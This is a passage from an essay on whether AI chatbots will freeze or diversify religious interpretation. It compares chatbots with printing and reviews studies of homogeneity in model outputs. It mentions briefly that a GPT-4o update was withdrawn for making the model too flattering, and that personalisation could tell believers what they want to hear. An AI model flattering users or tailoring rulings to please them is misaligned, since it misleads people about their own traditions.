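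A closed library can still freeze interpretation. Qiu and colleagues' threshold does not capture this, because λ₁ is zero and so the product is too. In their model a closed library is harmless, since users keep taking readings and eventually outweigh an adviser that never learns. But most believers do not interpret the sources for themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues' model is a better guide here, if extended slightly beyond the range they study to an AI that never updates. If everyone gives that AI a tenth of the weight in each round and the rest to one another, their average distance from its answer shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven, until they all end up at the library's answer. Slow updating looks good in Acemoglu and colleagues' results partly because their model includes no new evidence, whereas new questions keep arising in religious law.

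How quickly such a service goes out of date depends on the people who run it. Muhammadiyah's council can issue a fatwa on a new kind of loan and add it to ChatHPT's library the same week. With Dubai's Virtual Ifta, somebody had to notice that a question was missing before anyone could add it. Books go out of date too, but a Jew who looked up hearing aids in the *Shulchan Aruch* would find nothing and ask a rabbi. A chatbot with that book as its library might well improvise an answer.

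## What printing did to religious interpretation

People who write about AI and religion compare AI with printing more often than with anything else. Ahmad's history of how Muslims acquired religious knowledge, for example, places the press before cassette sermons and fatwa websites. Printers, like AI companies, could put the same words in front of very many believers. People who expect AI to make belief uniform can cite the standard printed Bibles and Qur'ans, while those who expect it to scatter authority can cite the Reformation. Printing contributed to both outcomes, so the comparison is useful only with some idea of when it made belief more uniform and when it scattered authority.

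### Whether print fixes a text

Before printing, scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a book by hand. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing reversed this process. A printer produced hundreds of matching copies, readers reported errors, and the next edition could correct them. She called the result "typographical fixity". Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study mainly of early modern London. Booksellers there pirated one another's books, and buyers could not assume that a book contained what its title page promised. Johns concluded that printed texts became reliable because guilds, authors and governments worked to make them so. He and Eisenstein debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002 without settling it.

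The history of the Latin Bible mostly supports Johns. In 1546 the Council of Trent declared the Vulgate, the traditional Latin translation, to be authentic and asked for a careful printed edition. Pope Sixtus V published one in 1590 and forbade anyone to alter it. He died that summer, the cardinals withdrew his edition, and in 1592 Clement VIII replaced it with one that differed in thousands of places. The presses could have reproduced either version, and Clement's remained the Church's official Latin Bible until 1979 because later popes kept it. But the episode also partly supports Eisenstein. Thomas James, a Protestant and the Bodleian Library's first librarian, was able to publish an embarrassing list of the differences in 1600 because he could compare surviving copies of both editions.

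The Qur'an that the Egyptian government published in 1924 is the usual Islamic example of print producing uniformity. Muslims accept several readings of the Qur'an, which are ways of reciting it passed down from early reciters through chains of teachers. The readings differ mostly in vowels and pronunciation, but a vowel can change a verse's meaning. One verse instructs believers to wash their faces and hands and wipe their heads before prayer. The grammar groups the feet with the parts to wash in the reading of Hafs, but with the head in al-Duri's reading.

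A government committee chose the Hafs reading for the Cairo edition of the Qur'an. Jadou Jibril, writing for the website Almuslih, says the committee wanted a unified text for religious education in Egypt, and he blames the edition's success for the widespread belief that the Qur'an has only one reading. Ingrid Mattson, a scholar of Islam cited in doc.surf's *Cairo edition*, thinks mass-printed copies reduced the diversity of readings. According to Bruckmayr (2024), Saudi Arabia's Medina Qur'an follows the Cairo edition to an important degree.

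Print probably gets too much credit for the spread of the Hafs reading, though. Ibn al-Jazari, a great authority on the readings who died in 1429, reported that people in Syria, Yemen, Egypt and the Hijaz (the region of Mecca and Medina) recited al-Duri's reading. Muhammad Sunni quotes a Jordanian thesis that connects the later change to Hafs with the beginning of Ottoman rule. no-stan (2026), a blog about printed Qur'ans, also credits the Ottomans and other non-Arab rulers, who in its view favoured Hafs because it is closest to ordinary Arabic. Neither is a strong source, but both put the change centuries before 1924. If they are right, the committee printed the reading that most Egyptians already used. Printers elsewhere reinforced other readings. Grodzki points out in *Between the Lines of the Ḥafṣ and Warš Readings of the Qur'an* that the reading of Nafi survives in print in north-west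 and west Africa.

Even a uniform text did not make practice uniform. Most Shia Muslims also recite Hafs, in which the verse groups the feet with the parts of the body to wash, but they wipe their feet because their jurists explain the grammar differently.

### Disagreement on the page

Some printers gave disagreements about a text a fixed place beside it. Daniel Bomberg, a Christian from Antwerp, printed the first complete Talmud in Venice between 1520 and 1523. He put the Talmud in the middle of the page, with the commentary of the eleventh-century scholar Rashi on one side and the *Tosafot*, notes by later French and German scholars who often dispute Rashi, on the other. Later printers kept his page divisions, which made it possible in 1923 to launch a programme in which Jews all over the world study the same page on the same day. According to Haym Soloveitchik, a historian of Jewish law,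 some 20,000 people came to Madison Square Garden in 1990 to celebrate the end of a seven-year cycle. He allows that some were sightseers, but those who had done the reading had studied the same pages, including many of the same disputes between Rashi and his critics.

The layout also left Spanish commentators such as Nahmanides out of the space beside the text, so a student had to look for their commentaries in other volumes.

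Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch* became a shared code in much the same way. Karo was Sephardi, and his rulings often differed from Ashkenazi custom. From about 1570, printers in Kraków set Moses Isserles's notes inside Karo's text, in a different script. For example, Karo permits rice at Passover, and Isserles adds that some forbid it and that Ashkenazi Jews should not depart from their custom. Sephardi and Ashkenazi Jews can therefore use the same book while following different customs.

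Not every rabbi welcomed such books. More than four centuries ago, Chaim ben Bezalel, who had studied with Isserles, objected to his handbooks of law partly because people who owned one would think less of their rabbis and consult them less. This is the third link of the feedback loop. His fear was at least exaggerated, since Jews kept asking rabbis questions and the codes themselves gave rise to a huge literature of commentary. But a code could not answer follow-up questions, so rabbis still had plenty to do.

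Rulers sometimes restricted the notes printed alongside scripture. The Geneva Bible of 1560, popular with English Protestants, had extensive marginal notes, some of which King James I considered seditious. When he commissioned a new translation, he allowed notes only to explain Hebrew and Greek words.

### Books and habits

*Rupture and Reconstruction* (Soloveitchik, 1994) examines what happens when believers begin to take their practice from books. Soloveitchik argues that Jews in Eastern Europe learnt most of their religious life by copying parents and neighbours, and that custom could have as much authority as a written rule. For example, Jewish law forbids separating waste from food on the Sabbath, yet Jews had always picked the bones out of their fish. A nineteenth-century scholar who could not find a good justification for this assumed that it must be permissible, because otherwise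 millions of devout people had been breaking the Sabbath for centuries.

Migration and the Holocaust broke up the communities in which people had learnt religious practice by copying others. Their grandchildren increasingly looked up the rules, and followed the books when these conflicted with custom. At the Passover meal, for example, a Jew must eat a piece of matzah at least the size of an olive. In the eighteenth century, some of the most famous scholars in Europe calculated that the customary piece was only about half as large as it should be, but practice did not change, even among the most scrupulous. Around 1940 Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz published a similar argument, and within a decade his larger measure had begun to spread. It is now close to standard among younger Orthodox Jews.

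Books had been available to Jews for centuries by then, so the press cannot explain why the same argument failed in one century and succeeded in another. Soloveitchik attributes the difference to migration and the influence of the surrounding culture. On his account, a written answer displaces a practice after something else has weakened it. This fits the earlier guess that chatbots will influence converts and isolated believers more than a man who prays beside his father every morning.

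Soloveitchik also describes how learning many opinions can lead people to the same practice. A person who learns from books finds several views of what God requires. He doesn't want to get it wrong, so he tries to satisfy as many of them as possible, which Soloveitchik calls "maximum position compliance". With matzah, that means eating the larger piece. As the community learns more opinions, its members behave more alike. Showing believers every view therefore doesn't guarantee that their practices will stay different. Chatbot users may do the opposite. Binyamin Chuta, the Haredi rabbi, predicts that people will pick whatever is easiest.

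Text-based religion also concentrated authority. In Eastern Europe, parents, teachers, synagogues and town rabbis had shared it. In the new communities, it passed to the heads of the yeshivas, a small number of men who had mastered the Talmud, and people now sought their guidance even on politics. Soloveitchik adds that the telephone, the newspaper and the cassette kept these men in constant touch with followers far away.

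Soloveitchik offers his account as an interpretation, and others have contested it. Hillel Goldberg, in *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, questions its evidence and methods. Eleff, in *Response*, summarises the essay as dating the turn to texts from the late nineteenth century, with a further surge after the Holocaust, so the change was not sudden. Soloveitchik has insisted that readers misunderstood parts of the essay, according to The Jewish Press (2022).

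### Readers who became interpreters

Martin Luther published his German New Testament in 1522, which let many people who knew no Latin read it or hear it read. Protestants agreed that scripture should settle disputes, but they did not agree on what it meant. When Luther met the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli at Marburg in 1529, they agreed on 14 of 15 articles of faith but disagreed on the last, about Jesus's words "This is my body". Luther thought Christ's body was really present in the bread, while Zwingli thought the words were figurative. That year Luther also published two catechisms so that pastors and families would at least learn the basics in the same way.

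Print and translation were not enough by themselves to start the Reformation. Printers had already issued 18 German Bibles before Luther's, beginning in 1466, without that result.

The Islamic case came later. *Technology and Religious Change* (Robinson, 1993) describes how Muslims had passed on religious knowledge for some 1,200 years. A student learnt a book from a teacher and read it back to him. If the teacher was satisfied, he gave the student an *ijaza*, a licence to teach the book. The licence named everyone who had transmitted the book since its author. Books were scarce. A scholar who had studied in Delhi in the early nineteenth century remembered that there were only 18 copies of Bukhari's hadith collection, and that three students in different parts of the city had to share one copy of another.

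Indian Muslims took up printing early in the nineteenth century, led by their religious scholars. The scholars had lost the support of Muslim princes under British rule, and they hoped that better knowledge of Islam would keep ordinary Muslims in the faith. They printed classics in runs of up to 10,000 copies and translated them into Urdu. At least 12 people or groups attempted an Urdu translation of the Qur'an during the century.

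The scholars meant these books to support teachers. Ashraf Ali Thanawi, who wrote a popular handbook for Muslim women, told his readers to show any new book to a scholar before reading it, and added, "without a scholar do nothing at all". Egypt's Grand Mufti gives similar but milder advice about chatbots. Many readers did not follow Thanawi's advice. Once people could read the classics without a teacher, Robinson writes, "any Ahmad, Mahmud or Muhammad could claim to speak for Islam". New movements multiplied, including the Deobandis, the Barelvis, the Ahl-i Hadith and the Ahmadis, which attacked one another in pamphlets. Two of the most influential thinkers, the modernist Sayyid Ahmad Khan and the Islamist Abul Ala Maududi, had no formal training as religious scholars.

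Robinson argues that print had these effects in combination with British rule, Christian missionaries and calls from inside and outside South Asia to renew Islam. Newspapers also increased the scholars' public influence while their monopoly on interpretation was collapsing. Robinson also warns that print had reached only part of the Muslim world. When he wrote, about 36 per cent of Indians and 20 per cent of Bangladeshis could read.

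Printing also brought back forgotten books. Ahmed El Shamsy's *Rediscovering the Islamic Classics* (2020) is a history of the editors who did this in the Arab world in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to Fani's summary of his argument in *Ahmed El Shamsy, Rediscovering the Islamic Classics* (2021), interest in the classical works had declined and copies had become scarce in Arab libraries. A small group of intellectuals tracked down the remaining manuscripts and republished them in large numbers. Qantara's *How the printing press saved Islamic classics from near extinction* adds that Western collectors had worsened the shortage by buying manuscripts.

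Ibn Taymiyya, the fourteenth-century jurist who counted a triple divorce as a single divorce, gained new readers in this period. Cairo publishers issued a collection of his fatwas about 20 years before Egyptian law adopted his position in 1929. Lawmakers can more easily adopt a minority opinion when it is readily available in print, though this order of events does not prove that printing caused the reform. Decades later, according to Robinson, the historian Emmanuel Sivan saw young people in Cairo and East Jerusalem snatching new editions of Ibn Taymiyya off the stalls.

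The editors tended to value early works over later commentaries because they believed Islamic scholarship had stagnated after a golden age. Historians increasingly reject that idea, according to Liebrenz in *Ahmed El Shamsy, Rediscovering the Islamic Classics*. Later commentators whom the editors thought dull were less likely to be printed.

### The ban that the sources do not support

A popular story holds that two sultans banned printing around 1500 and kept Muslims ignorant while Europe advanced. The story is probably wrong, which makes it a poor precedent for religious authorities trying to stop a new technology. Ahmad gives a version of it, writing that the Ottoman authorities resisted the printing press for two centuries, partly out of fear of errors in the Qur'an.

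Jewish refugees from Spain set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Jews and Christians continued to print in the empire. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, looked for evidence that the sultans had banned printing. She traced the story of a ban to early modern Europeans, who wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted the story from them, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. In the summary that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she concludes that the surviving sources do not support a ban.

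*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes a European account claiming that the Turks thought their scriptures would cease to be scriptures if printed. Such reluctance may have existed without any decree against printing. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, the sultan's 1727 decree authorised a press for Turkish books and listed as many as ten benefits of printing. Ottoman printing in Turkish and Arabic still did not begin in earnest until the nineteenth century.

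Historians still disagree about why Muslim societies took so long to adopt printing. Robinson thinks printing threatened the person-to-person teaching that made knowledge trustworthy. Schwartz objects to the question itself, because it assumes that print ought to transform any society it reaches and that the Ottomans need an excuse for waiting. Her objection weakens his inference that Muslims rejected the press for centuries because of how they taught, though it doesn't disprove his account of the teaching itself.

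The rumour's history is also an example of a small feedback loop without AI. Each writer who repeated the claim of a ban looked like another independent source, although they all relied on the same few reports.

### How well the pattern holds

In most of these cases, printing made copies of a text more alike and gave more people the means to interpret it. Luther's Bible and the Urdu classics fit this pattern well. So does Eisenstein's view, which Robinson quotes, that printing pushed Christianity in opposite directions, towards modern biblical criticism and towards rigid literalism.

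Institutions could prevent printing from multiplying interpreters. The Catholic Church standardised its Latin Bible and in 1564 required lay people to get permission before reading the Bible in their own language, so Catholic interpreters did not multiply as Protestant ones did. The Orthodox Jews whom Soloveitchik describes read far more than their grandparents had and deferred to fewer authorities. The timing also varied. Printers were selling the Bible in German for more than half a century before Luther's translation, while in India new Muslim movements appeared within a few decades of the first Muslim presses.

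Printing is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will freeze religious interpretation. It is better evidence about which features of printed books kept interpretation varied, and researchers can then check whether chatbots share those features.

### Where AI differs from a printed book

A press copies an interpretation that somebody has already made, and the reader still has to decide what it means for him. At Marburg, Protestants drew two doctrines from one sentence. A chatbot does much of this interpreting for the reader. If it gives millions of people the same account of the sentence, it will make interpretation more uniform without changing the text, which is roughly the reverse of what printing did. This is the most important difference, but it depends on what people ask for. Someone who asks only whether to wash or wipe his feet gets a ruling, while someone who asks how the readings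 differ, and why Shia jurists take the verse as they do, can learn in ten minutes what once required a teacher and may start interpreting the verse himself.

A printed answer is also public. Indian pamphleteers could refute one another because everyone could buy the same pamphlet. In 1631 the royal printers in London left "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the authorities fined them £300 and recalled the Bibles. If a chatbot makes an equally bad mistake in one conversation, only one person sees it, and he may be the person least able to recognise it. But a private conversation also restores some of the contact with a teacher that printed books took away. Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century historian, thought that writing put an extra veil between a student and an author's ideas, and that speech brought the student closer to them. A chatbot can explain a passage and answer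 the next question, as a teacher would, although it has no *ijaza* and no chain of teachers behind it.

Printers could not change a book once they had sold it. By no-stan's count, the 1952 edition of the Cairo Qur'an corrected about 900 details of the 1924 edition, mostly pause marks, and anybody who owns both can check. A company can alter a chatbot overnight for all its users, who have no earlier copy to compare it with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Users noticed because the change of tone was obvious. They would be much less likely to notice if a new version began to favour the Shafi'i position on combining prayers over the Hanafi one. But a company can also correct a bad answer in an afternoon, whereas the Church took two years to replace Sixtus V's Bible with a new edition.

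By 1500 printers also worked in more than 200 European towns, and if one city suppressed a tract, a printer in another could reissue it. Far fewer companies build the leading language models, and most believers who consult AI seem to use one company's chatbot. The contrast in numbers is not absolute, since there were printing monopolies too and a religious movement can now run its own chatbot. Printers and AI companies differ more in what they contribute to the text. Bomberg could print the disputes between Rashi and the Tosafot without having an opinion about them. OpenAI cannot avoid influencing how ChatGPT describes such a dispute, even if nobody at the company has heard of it, because its training choices determine which view comes first and whether the other appears at all.

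Finally, a printed page can show a reader a disagreement that he was not looking for. A Sephardi who checks the rule about rice in the *Shulchan Aruch* finds Isserles's objection in the same paragraph and learns that Ashkenazim do otherwise. A chatbot can give both views, and often will if the user asks for them, but it writes a new answer each time, usually to fit the question, so a narrow question tends to get a narrow answer. An English reader who bought the King James Bible could still find an old Geneva Bible and see which notes had been left out, whereas a chatbot user who receives only Karo's half of the paragraph sees what looks like a complete answer.

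## Whether AI will make interpretation more uniform or more varied

If a chatbot gives Sephardi users only Karo's rule about rice at Passover and Ashkenazi users only Isserles's, each group knows less about the other, but the two customs remain as different as before. People who predict that AI will make religion uniform often have a different kind of variety in mind from those who predict that it will splinter religion, and AI could reduce one kind while increasing another.

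### Five kinds of variety

Variety can rise or fall at five levels:

1. Within one model: whether a model gives different answers when many people ask it the same question.
2. Between models: whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude differ from one another.
3. Among members of one tradition: whether Hanafis, for example, differ from other Hanafis.
4. Between traditions: whether Hanafis as a group differ from Shafi'is.
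5. Over time: whether believers in fifty years hold interpretations that nobody holds now.

Researchers have mostly measured the first two, which concern machines. The worry about frozen interpretation concerns people, and above all the fifth level.

The levels can change independently. Suppose a town has 100 Shafi'is and 100 Hanafis. The Shafi'i school lets worshippers join the noon and afternoon prayers because of rain, and the Hanafi school does not, but 20 people in each group follow the other school's view. The table gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 2 when two positions are equally common. The last column divides the town's figure by the groups' figure, giving 1 when the groups have the same mix of positions and 2 when they have no position in common.

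| What people do | Within each group | Whole town | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, 80 in each group follow their own school | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Each group gets its own chatbot, and everyone follows it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both groups use one general chatbot, and 90 per cent take the Shafi'i view | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| People choose whichever view suits them, and each group splits evenly | 2 | 2 | 1 |

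The whole town scores 2 in three of the four rows, so counting opinions across the town would not reveal that the groups have hardened in one of those rows and dissolved in another. The table also leaves out the fifth level. The town could score 2 for a century without anyone proposing a third position.

### How alike the models' answers are

The best-known evidence of uniformity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 26,000 open-ended questions from WildChat and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. The paper compared the answers using an embedding, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts score 1 if their lists point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. In 79 per cent of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one question had an average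 similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

In the study's most striking example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

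Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent. The models had one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones, such as a glacier or a candle. This is hardly more varied than two clusters, but if the rare answers are already there, a different prompt might bring them out. The tail came largely from five models that replied with a list of metaphors, so a believer who asks once and gets one ruling will probably get the most common one.

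A second criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline, the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence under the stricter comparison. Embedding similarity would probably be an even worse measure for religious law, where opposite rulings can share almost every word, as in "Rain permits joining the noon and afternoon prayers" and "Rain does not permit joining the noon and afternoon prayers".

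Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with. People have linked time with rivers since at least Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing it may be accurately reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and left them out. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind. This does not show that models are varied.

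*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI answers to the same questions. The human answers came from 195 debates in a *New York Times* series, in which invited writers each answered one question in a short essay, and 61 longer forums from the *Boston Review*. The researchers put the questions to five models from different companies. Another model extracted each essay's main and supporting arguments and judged which ones substantially overlapped. It agreed with human annotators on 93 per cent of a sample. An argument counts as unique if nobody else in the same group and debate made roughly the same one.

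| Share of arguments that were unique | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

About 77 per cent of the models' main arguments in the *New York Times* debates matched something a human had written, but the five models kept producing the same one. They also hedged more than people did, which is weak evidence against Dag's fear of a dogmatic, overly authoritative AI.

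One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. One of the nine human writers argued that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred, which psychology cannot fully explain. Only one model made that argument, and only after the researchers asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible.

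Across the *New York Times* debates, a typical model given this request for diversity produced between 50 and 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together produced 73.9 per cent. The five models together produced 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that one person had made. Ibn Rushd's ruling on the murder in Cordoba began as an argument that only he made, and his own students disagreed with him.

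The gap between people and models is real, but 65.3 per cent is probably too high a standard. Editors choose debate contributors who will disagree, and nine imams from one city might sound much more alike. Kim and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to legal reasoning, where their measure would miss some of the variety. If eight jurists, two from each Sunni school, ruled on joining prayers in the rain, each would agree with at least one other, so none of the rulings would count as unique even though the eight held three different positions.

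The figures for supporting arguments may matter more for religion, because the reasons for one ruling can shape later ones. Rabbis drew on their reasons for forbidding people to switch on a light on the Sabbath when they had to rule on hearing aids. If every model gives the same reason for a ruling, the next ruling is likely to be the same too. The figures compare essays that share a main argument, in 16 debates from each publication. Kim and colleagues also gave the models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. When one model wrote as several people, only 18.4 per cent of its supporting arguments were unique. Telling a chatbot to answer as a Hanafi imam from Bradford may therefore change its conclusion more than its reasoning.

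Kim and colleagues found one possible cause in the programs that developers use to score answers. All six scoring methods they tried gave higher scores to essays with common arguments than to essays with unusual ones, though one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues, who had 25 people judge each answer, found that automatic scorers matched human ratings less well when the people disagreed. A Hanafi and a Maliki rater might well prefer different answers about rain, and a single score cannot represent both preferences.

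### Whether people keep their own approach

Models can give similar answers without making people similar, because people may edit, ignore or argue with what they get. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for uniformity in finished work by analysing 61,565 programs that people published between 2019 and mid-2026 while competing on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. Everyone in a contest tries to solve the same problem, so differences between their programs reflect their choices.

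Burtch compared the programs' literal code, such as variable names. He also compared their approach, using a code-search embedding that places programs close together when they do similar things. After the release of ChatGPT, the programs in a contest became steadily more alike in their literal code, but he found no significant change in the trend for their approach. The convergence was strongest in variable names and routine steps such as loading data, while the choice of machine-learning method was unaffected.

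His title comes from the "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Programmers had long liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the programs that set a seed used 42.

Burtch thinks people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model, so only the rest converges. This distinction is useful for religious questions. A Hanafi who asks how Hanafis perform the dawn prayer has chosen his school and leaves the wording to the model. Someone who asks whether he may join two prayers also leaves the choice of school to the model, possibly without knowing there was a choice to make. Laymen who defer to jurists on such matters leave far more of the substance to their adviser than a Kaggle contestant does.

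Contestants also have a reason to differ because they are trying to beat one another, while a believer has no such incentive to hold an original view of rain. Burtch expects ideas to converge more where people have no incentive to be distinctive or think the model knows better. His main result therefore probably applies better to rabbis and muftis who use AI to write up rulings they have already reached than to people who ask it what to do. Even on Kaggle, approaches were slightly more alike on one of his two measures in contests with more signs of AI-written code. The increase was about half as large as the increase in similarity of the code itself.

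Programs in the more uniform contests also lost more of their score when Kaggle tested them on data the contestants had not seen. Burtch treats this only as a correlation, but one would expect it if people who work alike overlook the same things. A chatbot that repeated the Jordanian board's blurred account of the Malikis and Hanbalis to hundreds of imams could cause a similar problem, because an imam who asked a colleague for a second opinion might hear the same mistake again.

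### Where more variety could come from

Every major religion now has chatbots. Open Forum mentions a Jewish one from Rabbi Nechemia Coopersmith and a Hindu one, GitaGPT, that answers from the Bhagavad Gita. Ahmad compares sectarian chatbots, such as WisQu, with fatwa websites, which had already split by sect and school. If Kim and colleagues' result also holds for these chatbots, those from rival sects could reach opposite rulings using much the same style of argument.

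AI also makes minority opinions easy to find. A woman whose husband has pronounced a triple divorce can now learn about Ibn Taymiyya's view in a minute, if she thinks to ask whether anybody disagrees. The answer she gets depends on how she asks. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The rewordings spread the answers out, and one measure of spread more than tripled under the poet instruction. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers were too strange to classify.

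This suggests that getting a model to avoid clichés is easier than getting it to produce new ideas. That is less of a problem in religious law, because the alternatives already have names. A believer can ask what the other schools say and check the answer in a book. Asking a chatbot for an original ruling would be a much worse idea. But learning several opinions does not always make practice more varied, as the spread of the larger piece of matzah among Orthodox Jews showed.

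The largest increase in variety might come from people who leave the schools behind. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, Singler explains how the "religious improvisation" she described works. People discover that they can push a model into spiritual conversation, and its replies then confirm spiritual narratives "because they have been trained on them". If so, the improvisers may be less original than they feel, since the same model could give two strangers rather similar private revelations, assembled from the same texts.

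It is unclear how many such beliefs will last. Ritter reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that some religious communities worship chatbots as divine. But the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church devoted to a superintelligent AI in 2017 and relaunched it in 2023, and it seems to have struggled to get started, according to the University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?* Singler (2026) asks in *Religious apps and AI*, "What use is a god in your pocket if he no longer answers?" A company can retire a model or change its character. Someone whose faith consists of conversations with that model may have nobody else who shares that faith, whereas a congregation that loses its imam still has its members, building and books.

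The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to bring radical change in general. He argued on his blog in March 2023 that nobody at the beginning of printing really knew what changes it would bring, and that people are in a similar position with AI. If he is right, religious interpretation is unlikely to stay frozen when so much else is changing. But his argument also weakens confident forecasts, including the forecast that interpretation will become more varied.

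### Groups that survive and harden

Ahmad uses the phrase "algorithmic pluralism" for a future in which each denomination or movement has its own language model. Believers would probably trust a chatbot from their own community more, but he fears that they would retreat into echo chambers and that sectarian divisions would deepen. This future corresponds to the second row of the table, where the groups are as far apart as possible and everyone within each group agrees.

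Ahmad also warns of the opposite fault, which he calls "sectarian drift". A chatbot that mixes Sunni and Shia law, or two Sunni schools, without saying so will gradually blur the traditions. Developers can avoid drift by restricting a chatbot to one school, but that encourages hardening. He recommends that chatbots label the school behind each answer and show other authoritative opinions, which would reduce both risks.

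Hardening would reduce tolerance between groups as well as variety within them. Jurists' acceptance of *ikhtilaf* depends on people knowing that those who differ from them have respectable reasons. Hanafis and Shafi'is often pray in the same mosque. A Hanafi whose chatbot has never mentioned that Shafi'is recommend the *qunut* at dawn may conclude that the man beside him is praying wrongly, even though the two schools differ no more than before.

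In *L'intelligence artificielle religieuse* (2025), François Mabille, a political scientist at the French think tank IRIS, describes three dangers that he calls dogmatic simplification, doctrinal rigidification and algorithmic heresy. They affect the variety of interpretation in different ways.

Simplification means reducing doctrine to instant verdicts, such as permitted or forbidden, pure or impure. Muslim jurists traditionally sort acts into five categories: obligatory, recommended, neutral, disliked and forbidden. Many disagreements between schools are about whether an act is recommended or merely allowed. A chatbot that answers only "permitted" or "forbidden" would leave out those disagreements, even if all its verdicts were correct.

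Mabille expects rigidification, the imposition of a single framework, mainly from state-backed models. He argues that whoever chooses the texts for a religious AI is in effect drawing up a canon. His main example is Diyanet AI, which he says encodes the Turkish state's official Hanafi doctrine. Many of Turkey's Kurds are Shafi'i, so if they adopted it, Islam within Turkey would become less varied, though it would remain distinct from Indonesian Islam. He describes something similar in India, where Ask Gita AI presents itself as a universal moral guide but, he says, relies on one modern reading of the Bhagavad Gita, which Hindus have interpreted in many ways.

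Mabille uses "algorithmic heresy" to mean a new doctrine that nobody intended, such as one that a model creates by combining verses from different traditions. ‘Ayyad fears a similar result within Islamic law, a marriage with neither a guardian nor witnesses. Allowing such a marriage would add a position that no school has held, which is the opposite of freezing. But if one popular model gave the same combination to everyone who asked, the result would be both new and uniform.

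Mabille's note is an essay with three brief case studies and no measurements. He observes that a Salafi AI does not preach like a Shia one, then immediately writes that religious AIs homogenise belief. Elsewhere he writes that each believer can now compose a personal "algorithmic catechism". These claims could all be true, though they seem to conflict, if the first is about separate traditions, the second about people who share a chatbot and the third about individuals.

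### Conditions that favour each outcome

The number of suppliers limits how much variety general chatbots can offer. If OpenAI's share of religious questions matched its 77 per cent share of the general market, and each company's model always gave one ruling on a disputed question, the effective number of rulings believers received would be at most about 1.7 (1/0.77²), even if every rival disagreed with ChatGPT and with one another. The figure for the four Sunni schools on joining prayers in the rain is about 2.7. More suppliers would help only if their models differed, and the five companies' models in *Argument Collapse* mostly did not. Models do differ in how they treat conversion between religions, so they may be less alike on some religious subjects than on the topics of newspaper debates.

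A chatbot's default answer to a plain question probably matters more than the number of companies, because most people will not ask for views they have never heard of. If the default is one ruling, people from different schools will drift towards it. If the chatbot first asks which school the user follows, it will keep the schools apart but make the members of each more alike, and it will need another approach for the many people who do not know their school. If it lists all the views, the outcome depends on how people choose, and they may all choose the easiest.

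Personalisation can make interpretation more uniform or more varied, depending on what the system adapts to. When ChatGPT tailors its answers to Tawheed Khan's Hanafi school, it keeps him close to other Hanafis. A system that adapts to what he would like to hear would gradually separate him from them. By Mabille's account, YouVersion, an American Bible app, is closer to the second kind because it matches readings to the user's emotional state.

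States can make belief more uniform within their borders while differences between countries remain. A government that runs the only approved religious chatbot controls the default answer for everyone who uses it. But people who distrust official clergy may use a foreign chatbot instead, in which case the state's effort would move questions from its own muftis to an American company.

Current conditions favour uniformity among ordinary believers who put plain questions to a general chatbot, because one supplier dominates and Muslims from every school use the same service. Groups that harden around their own interpretations are more plausible in movements such as Muhammadiyah, which have their own institutions and chatbot. Probably only a minority of believers will improvise their own interpretations, although even a small minority of ChatGPT's users could be millions of people.

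### Observations that would tell them apart

Researchers could ask the same believers about fifty disputed questions every two years and calculate the columns of the invented town's table for real communities. The outcomes would leave different traces:

| Outcome | Variety within groups | Distance between groups | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
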